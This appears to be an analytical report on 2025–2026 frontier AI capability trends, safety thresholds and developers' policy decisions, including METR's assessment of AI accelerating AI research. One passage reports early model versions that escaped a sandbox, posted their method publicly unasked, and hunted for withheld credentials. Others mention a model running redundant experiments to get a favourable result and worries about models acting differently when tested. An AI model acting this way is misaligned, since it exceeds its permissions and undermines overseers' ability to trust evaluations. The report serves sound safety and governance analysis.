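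The earlier checkpoint had not completed Cooling Tower. A model with a 30% chance of success would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so the improvement was probably real if AISI gave the earlier checkpoint a similar number of attempts. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new release. Because a test result applies to a particular checkpoint, a developer who keeps training a model under the same name needs to test it again.

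On the ranges, models can use up to 100 million tokens, forty times the 2.5 million allowed on the shorter tasks. AISI found that performance would probably keep rising with even more tokens, and that recent models gain the most from larger budgets. The limit on the shorter tasks therefore makes the jump look smaller than it was. The ranges contain no active defenders, so success on them is weak evidence of how a model would do against a well-protected network.

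### Why nobody could measure the full jump

METR had a similar problem with software tasks. On 8 May it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its results, with a 50% time horizon of "at least" 16 hours because its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The usual uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction would give a range of roughly 8 to 32 hours, and the shortage of longer tasks probably pushes the upper end higher.

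That range is compatible with almost any account of the jump. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. At METR's doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, the horizon would have reached 19 hours by the announcement, so a true horizon of 16 hours would put Mythos Preview slightly below the trend. Todd noted that METR's results had tracked Anthropic's AECI fairly closely, and estimated from this that the horizon was around 40 hours, which is longer than METR's longest task, at about 30 hours. A 40-hour horizon would mean about five months of progress in two, putting the model three months ahead of the trend, compared with five months on the AECI. Because the estimate relies on the AECI, it can't confirm that the model was ahead of trend.

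METR's 80% horizon is several times shorter and so remains easier to measure. According to AISI, including Mythos Preview changed its doubling time since late 2024 only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4. However, a single model at the end of a long series rarely changes a fitted rate much.

Saturation caps percentage scores and makes time horizons imprecise. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic used, in all ten attempts at each, and a model twice as capable would have got the same result. A fitted scale such as a time horizon has no ceiling, but a model that passes nearly every task could belong almost anywhere above the hardest one, so the estimate depends more on the statistical method than on the model. In the margin formula, *E* covers this kind of error, which is largest when a developer most needs to know how much a new model has improved.

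Testing a model also takes METR at least one to two weeks. In May, METR had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the two releases that could best have shown whether Mythos Preview was an exception. By December, it was featuring an article whose title describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

### A single step or a faster trend

Epoch AI never published a score for Mythos Preview. People outside Anthropic converted the model's AECI score to Epoch's scale and got about 161, which Todd thinks is slightly too high. On the day of the announcement, the trend for reasoning models was at 159.5, with a 90% range for the next record of about 157 to 164, so Mythos Preview was roughly in line with the public index's trend.

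Mythos Preview could be a jump for Anthropic and still be close to the industry trend because Anthropic had been behind. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, two points below the public trend line. Going from 155 to 161 in two months is a large step for one company, but the record across all companies was already 158.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 sixteen days after the Mythos Preview announcement.

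Epoch AI has scores for the models that came next:

| Model | Release, 2026 | Score | Distance from the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | −2.1 |

The July models were below the line, and in September GPT-6 Astra only brought the record back to it. If Mythos Preview had begun a much faster trend for the whole industry, the July models should have been well above the line.

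In the spring, Todd considered four explanations for the result. It could be a fluke, perhaps with some catching up by Anthropic. Anthropic could have increased its training computation by an unusually large amount, which it could not repeat at the same pace. Models could be learning general skills for long tasks, in which case progress on those tasks should keep speeding up. Or AI could already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the first two were the most plausible.

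Some evidence supports the explanation based on size. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Zvi Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, because Claude Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old trend line. Anthropic (2026) found in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either.

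Over the longer period from Claude Opus 4.6 in February to Claude Opus 5 in July, the Opus models also improved at almost exactly the same rate as the frontier as a whole. Their score on the public index rose by 6.6 points, equivalent to 14.3 points a year. By July an Opus model had reached about the level that outsiders had estimated for Mythos Preview in April. This is what one would expect if a larger model had reached that level a few months early and smaller models had then caught up at the normal rate of progress.

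The hacking results fit that account less well. GPT-5.5 came from a different company and also far exceeded AISI's trend, so a single large training run at Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. The standard version of GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on Epoch's general capability index, 1.5 points below the trend line. A model can therefore make a large jump in a skill that a red line covers while being unremarkable in general capability. The two companies may have trained their models on similar programming and security tasks at about the same time, or both models may have passed a threshold at which long attacks become feasible. Either would produce a jump in hacking ability with little effect on a general index.

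### METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed

The strongest evidence for a lasting change came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

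Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind this conclusion:

| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| Values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3× or 3× |

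The step at Mythos Preview could account for much of the 1.9. Suppose Anthropic's models had gained 13.6 points over the year, as before, plus a single extra step of 5.8 points. The total would be 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. A straight line fitted to the year would rise at about 1.6 times the old rate, because a step in the middle of a period adds more than its own height to the line's rise. A rate of 1.6 is inside METR's interval, so the slope alone doesn't rule out one large step with ordinary progress before and after it, although 1.9 remains the better estimate.

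As a rough check, the next table compares the same two periods on Epoch's public index, using the first and last record in each. The record did not rise between June and the end of August, so the table shows the later period's rate up to two different dates.

| Best score of | March 2024 to October 2025 | Then to 9 June 2026 | Then to 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 points a year | 22.4 (1.7×) | 16.9 (1.3×) |
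| Any company | 14.8 points a year | 18.2 (1.2×) | 13.5 (0.9×) |

Progress in Anthropic's models sped up on the public index, but by somewhat less than METR found. The uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score alone means the estimate of 1.7 could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.1. There is no clear change for the industry as a whole. Its figure of 1.2 is slightly inflated because the record score in October 2025, the starting point, was about two points below its trend line.

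METR suggested two reasons why its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, so that its scores measure progress more accurately. The first explanation would undermine the higher estimate and the second would support it, but the published data aren't enough to determine which is right.

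### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's estimate matters more for the future if AI is causing the acceleration, because better models would then speed up work on their successors. Anthropic had argued in April that this was not yet happening on a large scale. Its technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. But research also needs computation to test ideas, and the company estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. It had also followed up several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought.

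Todd used a much lower productivity estimate, from Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, who put the true gain at about 1.6×. Todd thought this would speed up progress by about 1.2×. Anthropic's and Todd's figures differ in a second way that matters more. If progress depends on productivity *u* through a simple power law,

$$\text{speed of progress} = u^{\varepsilon}$$

then Anthropic's estimate, in which a fortyfold gain only doubles the pace, implies that ε is about 0.19. Todd's figures imply about 0.39. With the higher value, a sixfold gain in productivity would be enough to double the pace, and the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would already raise it by 70%. So a company could be close to a self-reinforcing acceleration or very far from one, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

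METR's November estimate is closer to the first possibility. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but judged that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's point that the bend in its index could only reflect help from earlier models, and that any contribution from Mythos Preview itself would appear later.

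The attribution is still the weakest part of the assessment for outside readers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain. METR also did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Recent models have improved most on tasks with clear answers, so the pace may be slower for open-ended work.

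If AI is responsible for most of the speed-up, the rate may not stay at twice the old one. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The extrapolation is an extreme case, but even a mild version would soon make a developer's estimate of *r*, the rate of progress in the margin formula, too low.

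### A steady rate at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported no such change a month earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the research while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

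Gemini 4 Argon scored above Google's trend. Google attributed this to more computation and investment by the organisation, much as Todd had explained Mythos Preview by its size. Such an increase may be impossible to repeat every few months, but it uses up a margin as quickly as one from AI-assisted research.

The two companies' findings don't contradict each other. The companies used different indexes, and only Anthropic's had an outside assessment of this depth. Anthropic may also have gained more from AI, or started from a lower level. More recent remarks from Google DeepMind are closer to METR's view. In an interview that The News International reported in late November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. That could be true even if the pace of progress was steady, as long as AI's contribution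 was growing while other sources of progress, such as new ideas from people, were getting harder to find.

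## What happened when models reached the red lines, 2025–2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide five times whether their AI had outgrown its existing safeguards.

| Date | What the company assessed | Red line | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping novices obtain weapons of mass destruction | Could not rule it out, so added safeguards |
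| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High level for biology | Treated as crossed |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity | Treated as crossed |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None for cyberattacks, one for AI research | Restricted the release, judged the research line not crossed |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's own research | AI doubling the pace of AI progress | Declared the line met |

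In the first three cases, the companies acted because they could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the red line, although no test had shown that it had.

### Claude Opus 4

The line for Claude Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic could release a model with the ordinary level 2 safeguards only if it was sufficiently far from that line.

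Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the warning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. That model was far enough below the line, but it had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic expected that a model would soon approach or cross the line, so it decided to give its next top model the level 3 safeguards whether or not they proved necessary. About three months later, Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic released it with the new safeguards and continued to study whether it needed them.

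The safeguards included separate AI models that read each exchange and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic had tested these on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by paying outsiders to look for ways around them. By its own count, Anthropic also had more than 100 security measures. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights, which makes the weights slow to steal because the file is so large.

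Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024, seven months before the release. This early start mattered more than the warning from the tests, because three months would probably have been too short if Anthropic had started from nothing.

Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day, improved only modestly on the weapons tests and stayed well below the red line. A developer who had tested only Sonnet 4 would have missed the larger model's gain.

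Critics focused on changes to the rules just before the release. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May, eight days before the release, it narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader accepted that the company had changed its original promise but asked whether it had technically broken it, since Anthropic never declared that the model had crossed the line.

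### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and kept only two of its four risk levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had warned in February, in the safety report for its deep research tool, that its models were on the cusp of this. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition, but it treated the model as High and switched on the matching safeguards before release.

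The High level for cybersecurity covers models that remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Here the warning was shorter and scores rose more steeply. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that scores on its hacking challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. That is a gain of 2.1 in log-odds, about the same as the step from GPT-4o to o1 on ARC-AGI. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model might reach the High level.

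Two months later, in February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, again without definitive evidence that the model could carry out an attack from start to finish. It added monitoring and a scheme that gives vetted security professionals wider access. GPT-5.3-Codex came six months after GPT-5, so a company that tested twice a year could have gone from a model that scored 27% to one treated as High with no test in between.

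### Mythos Preview and the missing line

Claude Mythos Preview made the clearest jump in hacking ability of any Anthropic model, but Anthropic had no red line for cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that might sabotage important work, and one for automated research. The safety report for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic wrote under an earlier version, covers the same four risks. In a footnote, Anthropic confirmed that its decision to withhold the model from general release did not stem from the policy.

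Anthropic saw early signs in training that the model would be unusually capable, so it held a 24-hour safety review, its first of this kind, before most staff could use the model. The announcement came six weeks after internal use began. Anthropic limited the model to partners who maintain important software and monitored them for misuse. It chose not to block their requests, because defenders also need to find flaws and test exploits. For later models on general release, it planned to block most exploit work and clearly malicious work such as writing computer worms.

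The precautions worked less well inside the company. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. It did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Other early versions searched for passwords and access keys that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. The company later admitted it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first let staff use them. Its automated safety tests did not reproduce well the long sessions on networked computers where these problems occurred.

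The public was therefore better protected than the company itself. The protection also depended on Anthropic's willingness to act where its policy required nothing.

### The AI research line

Anthropic had a red line for AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development could bring every other danger sooner. In April 2026, a model would cross that line if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview met neither condition, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

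The company had used a set of research tasks to rule out danger, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be near the red line. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them, as had the models just before it, so the tasks could no longer rule out danger.

One of these tasks, making a piece of low-level code run faster, also shows how much the scaffold can change a result. With the standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster, just short of the 200 that Anthropic treats as equal to eight hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, the same model reached 427 times, well past the 300 that Anthropic equates with forty hours. Changing the scaffold improved the result more than switching to Mythos Preview, a much more capable model from two months later, which reached 399 times with the standard scaffold.

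Anthropic therefore relied on experience and opinion. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. The deciding factor was the judgement of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to staff and watched how they used the model.

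Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to explain that judgement. In one, the model confidently gave two contradictory answers to a question that a quick test could settle, and the test showed that the second answer was wrong. In another, it ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a favourable measurement by chance. These are real weaknesses, but a few selected failures can't show how close a model is to the red line.

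### METR's objections to the evidence

METR reviewed several of the reports behind Anthropic's decisions, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In its 2026 reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low but often found the supporting evidence weak.

In its February 2026 report on automated research, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR found the survey too small and poorly framed, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had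 publicly reported that the model had automated a whole field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report also relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see.

METR had a similar reservation about Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. METR worried that the model might recognise safety tests and behave better in them. It was more confident that the risk was very low because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model has no such record.

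The most important disagreement concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". However, Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

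METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning line.

The reviewers' independence also varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For the November review, METR saw much more internal data and could disclose whether redactions had affected its conclusions.

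### How Anthropic came to declare the line met

Anthropic made the public declaration in its filings for a sale of shares. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a version from 26 October made no claim about the threshold. On 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it occurred. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic filed another version on 10 November that declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

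As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible. One is about a single model, and the other is about where the company's research is going. Since July, the policy had counted a doubling that Anthropic either observed or expected, so the company could declare the line met before any model had crossed it.

The same wording makes the August report look less reassuring. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes the speed already reached, but a company close to doubling its pace and still accelerating might reasonably expect to double it soon. On 6 November, four days before the declaration, Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company appeared to have crossed the line already. If the July models had crossed it, as METR thought possible, the declaration came almost four months late.

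No measurement could have determined the date precisely. METR's estimate of 1.9 was too uncertain to show whether the speed-up was above or below 2, and in Ho and colleagues' simulations even a doubling took two to three months to detect. A red line defined by a rate of progress is therefore hard to enforce without forecasts, and Anthropic was right to include them.

The safeguards were only partly ready. For this line, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, detailed records of all its important AI development, and a method of attacking its own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than outsiders do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the attack method for its biological weapons safeguards in October, three months ahead of schedule. It had launched the security projects by April, but the policy also calls for completing them.

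When a model crosses the line, Anthropic's main new duty is to get an outside review of any risk report from which it has removed important information. Crossing the line does not require a pause, and Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model.

### How the policies changed

Anthropic revised its policy seven times in 2025 and 2026. The table lists the changes that affect its red lines.

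| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Split the AI research line into two levels and stopped promising to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the level 3 security standard | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks at this level |
| February 2026 | Replaced fixed safety levels with regular risk reports, and separated its own plans from advice to the industry | Unclear thresholds, little government action, safeguards that no company can build alone |
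| April 2026 | Specified that "doubling" refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | The earlier wording allowed both readings |
| May 2026 | Redefined the line for new biological and chemical weapons | To follow the actual danger more closely |
| July 2026 | Specified that the research line is not crossed while overall progress is steady, even if AI is speeding it up | The line should mark the start of runaway acceleration |

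The sixfold buffer of 2023 had already disappeared, and Anthropic had admitted that its tests in one area were never explicitly designed to establish that buffer. The company thought the gap posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later. The July version, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, has no numerical buffer, and growth in effective compute no longer triggers a test. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses much greater risk. Anthropic suggests that earlier warning thresholds for the research line "may be sensible", but has not set any.

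In explaining the February rewrite, Anthropic said it had expected its thresholds to give clear answers but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity", above all in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

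Mythos Preview scored 0.57 on a quick test of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.22. This suggests that the model outperforms experts, but a slower trial suggests that it can't yet guide someone reliably through a whole task. In that trial, biologists with doctorates used the model to write a laboratory protocol for a virus. Their protocols averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Results from such trials are also noisy. A group using Claude Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than an earlier group using the older Claude Opus 4.5, perhaps because the later group had one day less to finish.

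Some of the new wording determined whether a model was over a line. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If the research line had meant a doubling of productivity, the model would have been well over it. Anthropic ruled out that reading on 2 April, five days before it announced the model. The clarification makes sense, because faster researchers still have to wait for computation, but Anthropic probably already knew which answer would be convenient when it made the change.

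The wording of the biological line caused similar trouble. Anthropic acknowledged in April that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to teams developing new weapons. In May it changed the line to cover models that can stand in for the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise need. The new wording is clearer and describes the danger more closely, and it also put existing models safely below the line.

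At least one revision was unfavourable to Anthropic. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older of its AI research lines. Later that month, it replaced that line with one about AI that has the opportunity to sabotage important work, and it believed several of its past models had already crossed the new line. It accepted that the new line applied to Mythos Preview and published a separate assessment of the risk.

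The baseline for the research line may matter more than any of these changes. The February version compared progress with that of 2018 to 2024. The July version uses the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen without much help from AI. On Epoch AI's index, the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. Doubling the first rate gives 12 points a year, which the industry passed in 2024. Doubling the second gives 28.

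Outside opinion on the rewrite was divided. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the reports and thought it better to admit constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. It also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher. It says the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has released one first, and that many outsiders regard this as a broken commitment. OpenAI had given itself similar freedom in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

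### What the margin formula gives with real numbers

Epoch AI's index provides measured values for the margin formula. Suppose a developer in early 2024 had left a margin of 6 points, equal to a year of progress at the old rate, and tested every six months. At that rate, progress between tests would have used up 3 points. Once progress reached 14 points a year, it would have used up 7, exceeding the margin without a sudden jump.

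A margin of 14 points, which equals a year of progress at the new rate, works better. The next table adds the shift of about 5 points that came with the first reasoning models, and then a 3-point error in the test.

| Case | Progress between tests | Level shift | Test error | Margin needed | 6 points | 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Holds | Holds |
| New rate | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | Fails | Holds |
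| New rate and a shift like that of 2024 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 | Fails | Holds |
| The same, with test error | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 | Fails | Fails |
| The same, with tests every three months | 3.5 | 5 | 3 | 11.5 | Fails | Holds |

The record suggests that the 14-point margin is about the minimum. The index rose by 12.7 points in the six months that ended with o1, and by 11.4 in the six months that ended with GPT-5.5 Pro. A 14-point margin would have left only 1.3 and 2.6 points for test error, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score alone was uncertain by about 5 points in each direction.

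Building safeguards also takes time. Anthropic took seven months between publishing its level 3 plans and releasing Claude Opus 4. If a developer needs that long and starts only after a bad result, up to thirteen months pass between the last good test and working safeguards. At 14 points a year, models would improve by 15 points in that time, even without any jump or error. Anthropic avoided this problem by starting early, which removes most of the building time from the delay. If the industry's pace doubled to 28 points a year, six months of ordinary progress would use up the whole 14-point margin.

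These figures show how quickly a margin can shrink, but the index doesn't measure harm. Nobody knows how many points separate a model that is a little useful to an attacker from one that is dangerous, and the number probably differs between biology and hacking. A developer who measured a cyber margin in index points would have seen nothing unusual in GPT-5.5, despite its jump in hacking ability.

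### Early warning, or moving lines

There is a strong case that developers responded well. Anthropic anticipated the biological risk one model ahead and had safeguards working when it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI warned the public months before each of its two High ratings. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public without being obliged to, and declared its research line met before it believed that any single model had crossed it. Each time METR examined Anthropic's claims in 2026, it agreed that catastrophic risk was low. A margin exists to make developers act before they are certain, so the system is working as it should when they take precautions without proof.

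The unfavourable reading, that the lines held partly because Anthropic could change them, is also strong. A red line was supposed to give a clear signal that outsiders could check, but in practice the companies decided for themselves when their doubts were serious enough. Anthropic reworded three of its lines between February and July 2026, while it was assessing models close to them. It also dropped its general promise to stop if safeguards were not ready. METR found the evidence for one low-risk conclusion inadequate, and thought Anthropic might have passed its research line months before saying so.

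The facts fit both readings because the problems had different causes. Sudden jumps caused the fewest problems. Hacking ability rose abruptly in OpenAI's tests in late 2025 and again with Mythos Preview, but both companies had precautions in place before the public could use the models. The main failure there was that Anthropic had not set a red line for hacking. The possible four-month delay on the research red line came from a gradual change in the rate of progress, which is hard to notice as it happens.

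Saturated tests were a bigger problem. In biology and AI research, Anthropic could no longer rule out danger because its models passed nearly every test it could run quickly. A wider safety margin can't fix that, because a developer has to know roughly how capable a model is before it can measure how far the model is from a red line. Harder tests would help, and so would slow trials with people, if the trials could finish before the next model arrives.

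Weak elicitation is a smaller but persistent problem. Besides the low-level code task, Anthropic found another case while assessing Mythos Preview: a software fault had limited some models to a fifth of their context window in tests. Repeating the tests for Claude Opus 4.6 did not change Anthropic's decisions, but it might have for a model closer to a red line.

The remaining disputes are about judgment calls, including the exclusion of insiders, the choice of baseline and the wording of "not yet by a factor of 2". Better tests would leave less room for such choices, but someone would still have to decide what counts as significant help or as a doubling. Keeping Mythos Preview off the open market was also a judgment call, since no rule required it.
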